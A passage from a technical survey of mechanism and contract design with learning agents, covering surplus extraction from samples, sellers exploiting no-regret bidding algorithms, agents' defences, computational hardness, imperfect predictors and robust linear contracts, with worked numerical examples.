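If the true probability is 0.4, she loses 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 on average when her site is rated good and wins 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 3 = 1 when it is rated bad, as in the original bet. If the probability is 0.6, she loses 2 and wins 3 on average, which is the right bet for that case. Either way, an honest agent breaks even, a liar loses 1 and the principal earns 2.5. The principal never finds out which probability is correct, and a guess based on the single sample would be wrong 40 per cent of the time. Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues (2021) emphasise in the published version, *Full surplus extraction from samples*, that the mechanism uses the data to build payments and not for statistical inference.

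If the principal has a list of m possible distributions, and d of them are linearly independent, he needs m − d + 1 samples, provided that each distribution would allow full extraction if he knew it. In the example, m and d are both 2, so one sample is enough. If the probability could also be 0.5, halfway between the other two, he would need two. Fu and colleagues prove that in the worst case no smaller number is enough.

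The paper compares betting with guessing in an auction where one of two bidders is slightly more likely to have the higher value, but the seller does not know which. If her advantage is 1 per cent, the seller needs on the order of 10,000 samples to identify her. Without samples, an auction that both bidders are willing to join, whichever of them has the advantage, earns at most a fixed amount, however large the total surplus becomes. If the payments depend on one sample, the seller extracts the whole surplus.

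Fu and colleagues conclude that the principal's exact knowledge of the prior may not be the main reason full extraction looks unrealistic. They attribute this more to two other assumptions, that the agents know the true odds exactly and that they accept any bet that is fair on average. The principal still needs a finite list that contains the true distribution. If the real probability in the digging job were 0.7, an honest agent would lose 0.7 × 2.25 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.375 on average from the bet in the table, so she would turn down the job.

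## Can the principal infer the agent's information by watching her learn?

A bet reveals the agent's information only if the principal will later see something correlated with that information. If they interact repeatedly, the agent's behaviour can provide this evidence. The principal can't use it under a nonresponsive mechanism, because such a mechanism never reacts to the agent's past responses.

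*Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) studies an agent whose type never changes and who hands her decisions to a learning algorithm before the first round. The principal knows the algorithm but not her type. One example is an advertiser who leaves her bidding to software. Unlike the agent in the stage game, she bids without seeing the current terms, then learns only whether she won the advertising slot and what she paid.

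### A price between two valuations

Suppose a slot is worth 2 to the advertiser with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise, with the same value in every round. A low bid loses and costs her nothing. A high bid wins the slot at the price the seller has set for that round. If the seller had to keep one price throughout, he would choose 1 and earn 1 per round, because a price of 2 would earn him only 0.8 on average. A high-value advertiser would then keep an information rent of 1 per round.

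The seller can earn more by pricing in two phases. He first sets a price of 1.50, at which a high bid gains 0.50 for an advertiser with a value of 2 and loses 0.50 for one with a value of 1. A standard algorithm such as EXP3 gives more weight to bids that have earned more, so it moves towards high bids for the high-value advertiser and low bids for the low-value one. Once the seller can infer the value from this pattern, he sets a price just below it, 1.99 or 0.99, for all the remaining rounds. High bids then earn slightly more than low ones, so the algorithm favours them and the advertiser buys. The seller's average earnings approach 0.4 × 1.99 + 0.6 × 0.99 = 1.39, and the high-value advertiser's rent falls from 1 to 0.01.

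Showing her the price in advance would only make this easier for him. If she bought whenever the price was below her value, a single round at 1.50 would reveal her type.

### How long the first phase takes

The seller can use the algorithm's regret guarantee to work out how long he has to watch. Suppose the algorithm keeps the advertiser's total external regret below 10,000 over 100 million rounds, which is roughly what EXP3 achieves, ignoring constants. At a price of 1.50, each wrong bid costs her 0.50, so she makes at most 20,000 wrong bids on average during the first phase. The limit must hold for the first phase by itself because the seller might stop selling afterwards, and the algorithm's bids cannot depend on whether he will.

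If the first phase lasts 400,000 rounds, the probability that at least half of her bids are wrong is therefore at most 20,000/200,000, or 10 per cent. The seller uses 0.4 per cent of the rounds and has at most a 10 per cent chance of misjudging her. He can reduce both percentages in a longer run.

A low-value advertiser may take longer to start buying, because her algorithm has just learned that high bids lose money. If the seller now charges 0.90, she can refuse for up to (10,000 + 0.5 × 400,000)/0.10 = 2.1 million rounds without exceeding the limit on her regret, which is still only about 2 per cent of the total.

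When there are more than two possible values, the seller starts with a price between the two highest values and lowers it until she buys. Okumura proves that this succeeds against every algorithm with no external regret. For any ε above zero, if the run is long enough, the seller earns at least the agent's value minus ε per round on average, whatever her value is. He needs no prior, only a list of her possible values and the limit on her regret. If he has a prior and maximises his expected revenue, the average payoff of every type of agent falls to zero.

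Algorithms with no swap regret are no safer, because they also have no external regret. Okumura also examines three algorithms that do well when the terms are stable but aren't guaranteed to do well on every sequence, and finds that they fail too. One tries each bid a fixed number of times and then sticks with the best, so the seller can raise the price as soon as the bidder stops exploring. Another keeps exploring in a way that depends on the bidder's value, which reveals it.

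### Testing the terms and leaving

The agent can defend herself with a different algorithm, which has three phases:

1. She tries every bid equally often, whatever her value, and records how often each one wins and what it costs.
2. She looks for the bid that suits her value best, while comparing the results of each bid she makes with the record from the first phase.
3. If the results of a bid depart from the record by more than chance would explain, she stops buying for good.

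The seller learns nothing from the first phase, because every type of agent behaves the same way. He has to choose the terms for that phase knowing only his prior, and if he changes them noticeably later, he loses the agent as a customer. He can therefore do little better than offer the terms that would be best in a single encounter. In the example, those terms are a price of 1, and the high-value advertiser keeps her rent of 1.

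Okumura proves two guarantees for this algorithm. If the terms come from the same distribution in every round, the agent's total regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. If the principal adapts to her behaviour and maximises his revenue, then in the long run each type earns at least what she would earn under his best one-round menu. The proof requires at least one more action than there are types, so the advertiser in the example would need a third bid.

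The second guarantee's worth depends on the seller's prior. If the chance of a high value were 0.6 instead of 0.4, his best price in a single encounter would be 2, and neither type would have any rent to protect.

The test is also imprecise. Over 100 million rounds, the agent tries each bid about 10,000 times in the first phase. If payments lie between 0 and 1, her estimate of the average payment has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the seller can raise the price by about that much without driving her away. As the number of rounds T grows, this margin shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4).

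A more practical difficulty is that the terms may change for innocent reasons. The advertiser would leave a seller whose costs had risen, and as Okumura describes the test, even a large enough price cut would trigger it. She would then want to come back, since she could gain from every later round. The threat to leave works only if she has committed herself to the algorithm and cannot restart it.

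An agent who uses this defence must sometimes accept external regret, because every algorithm with no external regret is open to extraction. Okumura concludes that when the other side reacts, no regret is a substantive assumption about behaviour, and one that agents may deliberately violate. This supports Camara and colleagues' decision to assume low regret only when the principal ignores past responses.

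### A buyer whose value changes every round

Research on exploiting learning agents began with a different kind of private information. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a buyer whose value is redrawn at random each round. It cites evidence that advertisers' bids on Bing are largely consistent with no-regret learning.

Their results concern mean-based algorithms, which almost always choose the response with the highest total payoff so far. EXP3 and several other popular algorithms are mean-based. When the buyer's value changes, she runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each value.

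In their example, the buyer's value is 1/4 half of the time, and otherwise it is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1. The best fixed price earns the seller 1/4 per round on average. The seller instead gives the item away to anyone who bids high in the first half of the rounds, then charges 1 for it in the second half.

| Buyer's value | Gain per round in the free half | What she does when the price is 1 | Average gain over the whole run |
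|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | Buys until two thirds of all rounds have passed | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Buys until the end | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Buys until the end | 1/2 |

When her value is 1/2, she loses 1/2 each time she buys in the second half, but high bids still have a higher total payoff because of the free items. For a sixth of the rounds she buys whatever her value is, and for the last third she buys half of the time, so the seller earns 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 per round. With more options and careful timing, he can get arbitrarily close to the buyer's average value of 1/2 without knowing the distribution of her values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

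The seller gains less if the buyer never bids more than her value. In the example, Braverman and colleagues give an auction that still earns him 7/24 per round by lowering the minimum bid partway through. This is more than 1/4, but in general he can no longer extract everything.

A better algorithm protects the buyer. In the example, a buyer with a value of 1/2 gains nothing, but if she had stopped buying when a buyer with a value of 1/4 did, she would have gained 1/6 per round. Braverman and colleagues construct an algorithm that also has no regret relative to behaving as if her value were lower. Her behaviour then approximately satisfies the same constraints as honest reporting in a one-round auction, so in the long run the seller can earn no more than he would by charging the best fixed price.

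The free items lure her only because she does not know the current price when she bids. If she saw the price and learned separately how to respond to each one, as the main model's definition of external regret assumes, she would soon stop paying 1 for something worth 1/2. Okumura's seller does not depend on hidden prices, because he profits from what her purchases reveal.

### When the principal knows what the agent wants

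A principal can exploit an agent's slow reactions even if she has no private information. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compare his earnings with U*, the most he could earn in one round by committing to a policy to which the agent gives her best response. Against an agent with no external regret, he can always get arbitrarily close to U* by repeating a suitable policy. They also give a game in which he can earn much more. In a slightly simplified version, the payoffs are as follows, with his first and hers second:

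| | She plays left | She plays middle | She plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| He plays top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| He plays bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the principal commits to a mixture of top and bottom, he can earn at most 0. Suppose instead that he faces a mean-based agent and plays top for the first half of the rounds and bottom for the second half. She plays left in the first half. In the second half, left's total payoff soon turns negative, while middle's is still far behind because of its losses in the first half. She therefore plays right, and he earns 2 in nearly all of these rounds, for an average of almost 1 over all rounds. She would have gained about 1 per round in the second half by playing middle whenever she played right, so her swap regret is large.

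Deng and colleagues prove that the principal cannot get more than U* in the long run against an agent with no swap regret. The same is true against any agent who has only two responses and no external regret, because with two responses, no external regret on every sequence implies no swap regret.

The work-or-shirk contract illustrates the case of two responses. Suppose a mean-based agent does not see the payment in advance, and the principal pays 1.875 for success in the first two thirds of the rounds and nothing afterwards. In the first part, working earns her 0.5 more per round than shirking. Working therefore builds up a lead in total payoff that lasts exactly until the end, so she keeps working without pay. The principal earns 0.1125 per round in the first part and 1.8 in the second, an average of 0.675. He would have earned the same by paying 1.25 for success throughout.

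*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that having no swap regret is also necessary for this protection. If an algorithm has total swap regret R on some sequence, there is a game in which the principal earns R/2 more in total than he would by committing to the best policy.

Lin and Chen extend these limits to contracts, persuasion and other problems in which the agent has no private information. If her average external regret is r, the principal can guarantee himself U* minus an amount of order √r with one fixed policy, knowing only the limit on her regret. If her average swap regret is s, he can earn at most U* plus an amount of order s, even if he knows her algorithm and changes his policy in every round. When both kinds of regret are 0.0001, he may fall short of U* by about 0.01 but can exceed it by only about 0.0001, ignoring constants.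 This asymmetry arises because the random mistakes discussed earlier can hurt him much more than they can help him.

The proof of the upper limit treats the principal's message and the agent's response as one longer message. An agent with no swap regret responds almost optimally to this longer message. On average, the interaction is therefore equivalent to a single round in which the principal commits to a policy and the agent responds almost optimally. No such policy can earn the principal noticeably more than U*.

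### Why the upper limit fails when she has private information

U* is now the most the principal can earn from a single policy for all types. In the advertiser example, it is 1, the revenue from a price of 1. But the advertiser's responses depend on her value as well as on the seller's messages. If her value changes every round and she has no swap regret for each value separately, the proof works only for each value separately. It then shows that the seller cannot earn more than 1.4 on average, which is what he would earn if he knew her value.

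Mansour and colleagues prove this weaker limit in general, and that in some games the principal does exceed U* against such an agent. They also show that private information does not affect the lower limit in the same way, since the principal can still earn about U* by repeating his best policy against an agent with no external regret for each type.

To restore the upper limit for types that change every round, Mansour and colleagues introduce a stricter measure, polytope swap regret. It treats a complete plan, with a response for every possible type, as a single action, and measures how much the agent could have gained by replacing each plan with another. An agent who keeps this regret low limits the principal to U*. They left open whether the agent must keep it low to enforce that limit. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, prove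 that she must, if her algorithm responds only to past payoffs and no type is negligibly rare.

None of this protects an agent whose type is fixed, because whatever the seller learns about her value in the first phase is useful in every later round. When her value changes at random, her past bids don't reveal her current value, so the seller can profit only from her slow reactions, and she can prevent that by using a better algorithm.

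The usual measures of regret do not capture this loss. A high-value advertiser who faces a price of 1.99 for most of the run is right to buy, and at that price she would gain nothing by acting like a low-value advertiser. But if she had bid low in the first phase, the price would have been 0.99 and she would have gained 1.01 per round instead of 0.01. She can see her mistake only if she accounts for how the seller reacts to her bids, as policy regret does.

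Braverman and colleagues point out that their model is mathematically equivalent to one with many buyers who each have a fixed value, arrive in random order and look the same to the seller. So it matters most whether the seller can recognise a returning buyer. An advertiser with an account is in the position Okumura describes, while one who could buy anonymously would be much safer.

### An agent who expects to be watched

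So far the agent has not considered how her behaviour affects later terms. Suppose now that the advertiser sees each price, knows the seller's two-phase plan and decides for herself when to buy. The first phase takes N of the T rounds. If her value is 2 and she buys from the start, she earns 0.5N + 0.01(T − N) in total. If she refuses to buy until the second phase, the seller takes her for a low-value advertiser and she earns 1.01(T − N). She therefore hides her value unless the first phase takes up at least two thirds of the rounds. With a first phase that long, the seller would earn about 0.86 per round, less than the 1 he gets from a fixed price of 1.

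Even with a cleverer plan, the seller cannot use what he learns from watching the advertiser to earn more than the best fixed price would, provided she knows his pricing rule and cares equally about all rounds. Her behavior then determines how often she wins and what she pays on average, and she chooses it with those results in mind. The seller could offer the same choices as a menu in a single encounter, where he cannot earn more than 1. Okumura's test gives similar protection to an agent who does not know the seller's rule.

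The result is different if she is impatient. Suppose she values each round's payoff at a fraction d of the previous round's, the relationship has no fixed end, and the first phase lasts n rounds. If she refuses throughout the first phase, she gives up 0.50 in each of those rounds and gains 1 in every later round, which is worthwhile only if dⁿ is greater than 1/3.

| Length of the first phase | She hides her value if d is above |
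|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.33 |
| 10 rounds | 0.90 |
| 100 rounds | 0.989 |

A seller who is much more patient than the buyer can therefore make the first phase long enough for her to reveal her value, and still profit from knowing it for most of the relationship. A large platform that deals with small firms short of cash may be in this position. The principal can also learn from behaviour when the agent has only a limited ability to distort it.

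An agent who hides her value also distorts what the principal learns about other agents. If high-value advertisers refuse to pay 1.50, a seller who assumes the slot is worth less than that to them will conclude that hardly anybody values it at 2. He may then keep his price at 1 even when enough advertisers value the slot at 2 that charging 2 would earn more.

The principal's own regret can be a poor guide here too. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (2024) considers a seller who can charge personal prices based on what buyers reveal, which is not always truthful. A seller who always charges personal prices has no regret in any round. But every seller algorithm with no regret leads to an average payoff strictly below the paper's benchmark, because to have no regret he must use personal prices in most of the rounds in which buyers are truthful. Like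 the advertiser's regret, his doesn't account for how the other side would have behaved if he had acted differently.

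## What does each step towards realism cost in computation and data?

A principal who has learned something about the agent still has to work out the best policy against her. If he knows her costs and the odds exactly, a computer can find that policy quickly. If he doesn't, he may need far more computation, far more data, or both.

### One linear program for each action

Suppose the principal wants the agent to take action i, which costs her cᵢ and leads to result j with probability qᵢⱼ. He looks for the payments tⱼ that cost him least on average, which means minimising Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ, subject to

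Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼtⱼ − cₖ for every other action k

and to no payment being negative. The payments enter both the objective and the constraints linearly, so this is a linear program, and the time needed to solve it grows only polynomially with the number of actions and results. The principal solves one such program for each action and then picks the action that leaves him the most.

Sometimes a program has no solution. Dütting and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Hermalin and Katz that a contract can induce an action unless some mixture of the other actions produces the same odds at a lower average cost. In the earlier example with three levels of effort, some effort costs 1 and full effort costs 2. If a fourth action cost 1.6 and had odds halfway between those of some and full effort, no contract could induce it, because choosing between some and full effort by a coin toss would produce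 the same odds at an average cost of 1.5.

Even when the calculation is easy, the answer can be odd. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, give an example with four actions and six results, in which the optimal payments are as follows:

| Value of the result to the principal | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the agent | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 |

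The principal keeps 2.95 of a possible 2.99, but pays the agent nothing for the best result and 3.93 for a slightly worse one. A salesperson on this contract would cancel orders to bring the total down. All four actions earn the agent the same 0.04, so a small error in the odds could move her to any of them. The best linear contract in this example pays her nothing and earns the principal 2.01.

### Hiding the agent's type

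Now suppose the agent has one of T types, which differ in their odds or costs, and the principal knows only how common each type is. A single contract may lead different types to take different actions, so to use the same method, the principal would have to solve one linear program for every way of assigning actions to types. With 5 actions and 20 types, that is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, programs.

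Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020) prove in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* that finding the best contract is NP-hard, so the difficulty is not just a weakness of this method. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also yield one for many other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Getting within some fixed percentage of the best profit is NP-hard too, even with only five actions. The same holds if the principal offers a menu of contracts and lets the agent choose.

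If the principal knew the agent's type, he could solve each type's problem separately, with 20 × 5 = 100 linear programs instead of 95 trillion. His profit would also rise. Guruganesh and colleagues show that, with n actions and costs that do not depend on the type, it can exceed the profit from the best menu by a factor of order n log T in the worst case.

Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Bayesian Agency*, strengthen the hardness result for single contracts. They prove that when there are T types, it is NP-hard to guarantee a share of the best profit that shrinks more slowly than in proportion to 1/T. For example, it is NP-hard to guarantee a 1/√T share, which is a tenth when there are 100 types. The share that linear contracts guarantee also shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so no efficient method can guarantee substantially more than a simple commission does.

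These worst cases involve rewards that become exponentially small as the number of types grows. Linear contracts perform much better if the principal can accept a small fixed loss in addition to a proportional one. For any factor ρ, they earn him at least 1/ρ of the best profit, minus an amount that shrinks exponentially as ρ rises. Making that amount shrink faster is again NP-hard.

*Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2022) finds that the best menu is hard to compute even with a fixed number of actions and only four possible results, a case in which the best single contract is easy to compute. The principal can avoid this difficulty by announcing a lottery over contracts for each type the agent might report. After she reports, he draws a contract and shows it to her before she acts. He can choose the probabilities by linear programming, and a polynomial-time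 algorithm gets him as close as he likes to the best possible profit.

| | Best single contract | Best menu without lotteries | Nearly best menu with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few types | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Two results | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Four results, many types | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| Many results, many types | Hard | Hard | Easy |

The lotteries are less realistic than they appear in the table. A best menu may not exist, because the principal can sometimes improve on any menu. The proof's limit on payments also grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so a nearly best menu could include enormous payments. An agent would have to believe that the principal could make these payments and that he ran the lottery honestly.

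### Learning a contract from results

So far the principal has known how common each type is. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption too. The principal starts without knowing the actions, costs, odds or types, and he never learns the state. In each round, he offers a contract to a new agent, who takes her best action, and he sees only the result. Each agent appears only once, so she has no reason to mislead him about later ones.

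The obvious method, trying a grid of contracts and keeping the best, fails because the principal's profit can jump when a payment changes slightly. In the work-or-shirk contract, he earns 0.675 on average by paying 1.25 for success, but only about 0.08 by paying 1.24, so a grid that narrowly missed the right payment could miss nearly all of the profit.

Zhu and colleagues found a way to change a contract slightly without risking a large loss to the principal. Suppose he adds to every payment a small fraction of the profit he would have kept from that result. This gives the agent a small stake in his profit. If she then switches to another action, it must be one that would have earned him more under the old contract, so he loses little more than the fraction he gave away. In the work-or-shirk contract, adding 1 per cent of his profit raises the payment from 1.25 to 1.2575, and she keeps working.

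With m possible results, their method has total regret of order T^(1−1/(2m+1)) after T rounds. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) reduces this to T^(m/(m+1)) and proves that no method can achieve a lower power. One reason for the improvement is that adding the same amount to every payment does not change which actions are best for the agent, so the principal can search over the m − 1 differences between payments instead of all m payments. The other is that when she changes a contract, the results whose payments rise relative to the others become more likely on the whole, which makes her jumps easier to map.

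The table gives roughly how many rounds it takes for average regret to fall to 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column measures regret only against the best linear contract.

| Possible results | Any contract, Zhu and colleagues | Any contract, Ai and colleagues | Linear contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10¹¹ | 1 million | 1,000 |
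| 10 | 10²¹ | 10¹¹ | 1,000 |

Zhu and colleagues had also published a lower bound, which Dütting and colleagues repeat in their 2026 survey. Ai and colleagues point out that it counts the outcomes inconsistently and its proof fails when there are more than two outcomes. Their own proof needs only one type of agent. The exponential lower bound therefore comes from the principal not knowing how an agent responds to incentives, and it would hold even if all agents were identical.

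An employer who rates work on a ten-point scale instead of as pass or fail can set finer incentives, but he may need a hundred million times as many rounds to find the best ones. With a linear contract, he only has to learn what share to pay the agent, and if he sets it slightly too high, he loses only the excess.

A principal needs far less data if he can see each agent's type, even if only after committing to a contract. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025) studies a principal who learns from a sample of agents' types. A polynomial number of types is enough to find a nearly optimal contract if payments have an upper limit, but no algorithm can do so if they have none. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) uses the result for limited payments to obtain regret of order √(mT), over T rounds with m possible outcomes, when the principal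 sees each type after committing. With ten possible outcomes, his average regret falls to 0.1 in about 1,000 rounds, compared with 10¹¹ without this information.

But a principal with enough data may still be unable to compute the best contract. For agents whose types differ in only one dimension, *Single-dimensional Contract Design* (2025) gives an algorithm whose regret grows as T^(3/4), multiplied by a polynomial in the number of actions and results. The algorithm is slow, and the paper explains that the hardness of the underlying problem essentially rules out a fast one whose regret is polynomial in the size of the problem and grows more slowly than T.

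### Knowing the agent's algorithm is not enough

Perfect knowledge of the agent's behaviour does not solve the computational problem either. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) studies a principal who knows both parties' payoffs and the agent's exact learning algorithm. The algorithm is multiplicative weights (also called exponential weights), which gives each response a weight that grows exponentially with its total past payoff. The principal can therefore predict the agent's behaviour after any sequence of his own actions.

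They prove that, unless P = NP, the principal still has no polynomial-time method that always finds a nearly optimal sequence. Every polynomial-time method falls short of the best sequence in some games by at least a fixed amount per round, however long the game lasts. The proof builds games in which the principal's actions correspond to roads between cities. A nearly optimal sequence would reveal a nearly shortest tour of the cities, which is NP-hard to find. The fixed amount may be tiny, because the proof relies on the difficulty of finding a tour within about 0.2 per cent of the shortest.

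*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a broad class of mean-based learners. The problem remains hard even if the principal randomises. It is easy in zero-sum games, where he can best respond to the agent's current mixture of actions, and his total shortfall is at most the bound on her regret.

These results affect a principal who wants to exploit a learner, but not one who only wants low regret. Camara and colleagues compare the principal with the best fixed policy, so their mechanisms never have to find the best sequence. Their difficulty with the oracle is that the number of contexts is exponential. Assos and colleagues also note that researchers have found efficient strategies against learning agents in games where each party has only two actions, and in auctions, contracts and persuasion, which have more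 structure. The general result is therefore less of an obstacle for a principal in these settings.

### When the oracle is sometimes wrong

A real predictor of the agent's information will make mistakes. Suppose the principal has one for the task that is worth 4 to him and costs the agent 1 or 2, and it is right with probability a whichever cost she has. If he offers exactly the predicted cost, he earns 2 whenever the prediction is 2, because she always accepts that price. When the prediction is 1, he earns 3 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. His average is

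½ × 2 + ½ × 3a = 1 + 1.5a

The principal earns 2.5 if he follows a perfect predictor and 1.75 if he follows a coin toss. The safe price earns him 2, so he should follow the prediction only if it is right more than two thirds of the time.

The accuracy the oracle needs depends on how much the principal can earn without it. In the work-or-shirk contract with an informed agent, he earns 0.9 by always paying 1 for success and 1.0 with a perfect oracle. If the oracle's prediction of whether she would work is right with probability a, he earns 0.8a from the moderate tasks and 0.1 × (1 + a) from the trivial ones, for a total of 0.1 + 0.9a. This exceeds 0.9 only if a is above 89 per cent. A wrong prediction on a moderate task loses him 1, which is ten times the average gain per task from a perfect oracle.

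If the principal doesn't know how accurate the predictor is, he can hedge. In the task, he could follow a prediction of 1 only some of the time and otherwise offer 2. Computer scientists judge mechanisms that use predictions by their consistency (how well they do when the prediction is right) and their robustness (how well they do when it is as wrong as it could be).

| How often he follows a prediction of 1 | Earnings if it is always right | Earnings if it is always wrong |
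|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 2 |
| Half of the time | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Always | 2.5 | 1 |

For every 0.01 he gains in the good case, he loses 0.02 in the bad case, and no other way of using the prediction gives a better rate.

Small numerical errors are much easier to handle. Suppose the agent's cost is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2, and the prediction is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. If the principal offers the predicted cost, the agent refuses half the time and the principal earns 1.2 on average. If he adds 0.1 to the prediction, she always accepts and he earns 2.4 on average, nearly as much as with a perfect oracle. If he adds a margin equal to the size of the error, the predictor is worth using as long as its errors are smaller than 0.5.

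The principal could also estimate the predictor's accuracy from how often agents accept an offer of 1. But an agent who expects to deal with him again can bluff, as she could with the perfect oracle, and make a good predictor look worthless. He would have to offer somewhat more than her predicted cost to give her a reason to accept.

### Contracts that need less knowledge

The principal can choose a contract that requires less knowledge of the agent instead of trying to learn more about her. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but suspects she has others he knows nothing about. He wants the contract that gives him the highest worst-case payoff across all the actions she might have.

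Suppose he pays her a third of what she produces, and he knows of an action that would earn her 400 after costs. Whatever else she can do, she will choose an action only if it earns her at least 400. Her pay is then at least 400, and he keeps twice her pay, so he is sure of at least 800 on average. In general, if her share is s and her best known action earns her u, he is sure of

u × (1 − s)/s

Carroll proves that no single contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. The principal knows for certain only the least payoff the agent will accept. A contract can turn this into a guarantee for him only by tying his payoff to hers, and a linear contract ties them most tightly.

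Dütting and colleagues prove a similar result in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* for a principal who knows all of the agent's actions, with their costs and average results, but not the odds of each result. A linear contract again gives the best worst-case profit, because the principal's profit from it depends only on the averages.

The example with three levels of effort shows what each kind of knowledge is worth. Some effort costs 1 and produces 4 on average, full effort costs 2 and produces 6, and the possible results are worth 0, 1 or 7. The table shows what each contract earns the principal or, when he knows less, the least it can earn him.

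| Contract | He knows everything | He knows only costs and averages | She may have other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 3 for the result worth 7 | 3.5 | 2.29 | 0.67 |
| Pays a 50 per cent share | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Pays a 58 per cent share | 2.52 | 2.52 | 1.07 |

The first contract is optimal if the principal has full knowledge, but it is the worst of the three if he doesn't. If some effort actually produces 7 with probability 4/7 and nothing otherwise, its average output is still 4, but the agent now prefers it to full effort and the principal earns 2.29. If the agent knows a costless shortcut that produces 7 slightly more than one time in six, she will take it, and the principal earns only about 0.67.

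By protecting himself against unknown actions, the principal gives up about 1 of the 3.5 he could earn with full knowledge, and his guarantee is still low. Whether this is sensible depends on how likely he thinks such shortcuts are, a kind of belief that Carroll's model leaves out. A principal who is sure he knows the averages should pay 50 per cent instead.

In less extreme conditions, linear contracts often do reasonably well. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* proves that when the agent has n actions, the best linear contract earns at least 1/n of the optimal profit. The loss can be large only if there are many actions and both their costs and their average results vary enormously. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) shows that linear contracts are nearly optimal when the principal is uncertain enough about the agent's type. Linear contracts can still leave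 the agent close to indifferent between actions, so Collina and colleagues raise her share until her best response is clear.

Carroll's result assumes that the principal does not randomise. In *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) let him draw the contract at random and show it to the agent before she acts. The best guarantee then comes from randomising over linear contracts, and it can exceed Carroll's by an arbitrarily large factor. Randomising helps only if the actions available to the agent do not depend on which contract he draws. He gains nothing if he assumes that an adversary sees the drawn contract before choosing the worst set of available actions.

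Kambhampati and colleagues also show that, with this much uncertainty, the principal cannot improve his guarantee by offering the agent a menu of contracts, so he has no reason to ask her what she can do. She knows this exactly, and in the standard model he could use a menu to profit from her private information.

### Learning as a defence of the common prior

The learning results still give economists a reason to keep the common prior as a modelling device. Camara and colleagues describe their mechanisms as reductions to robust versions of ordinary policy design with a common prior, in which a forecast learned from past data replaces the prior. The principal ends up earning about what the common-prior model predicts if he has an oracle or if the agent knows no more than he does.

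Neither party has to start with this prior. An economist who solves the common-prior model can therefore be describing the outcome of learning, without assuming that the parties have always agreed. Here the shared prior comes from shared data, which also answers the objection that nobody can explain its origin.

However, the defence supports only the robust version of the model, in which the agent may make small mistakes. Economists usually assume it covers more. The optimal policy in the ordinary version can fail completely. For example, the best drug trial fails when the regulator's belief is slightly lower than the company expects. Learned forecasts are never exact, so the principal needs a margin for error that the textbook solution leaves out.

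It also covers only what both parties can observe. A standard common prior includes the odds of the agent's private signals, which the principal cannot infer from the states alone. Without an oracle, a principal who faces a better-informed agent still bears the loss that comes with informational robustness. Zhu and colleagues show that a principal who meets a new agent in every round can learn from results which contract does best against the whole mix of types. A patient agent who deals with him repeatedly, however, has a reason to distort whatever he is trying to learn.
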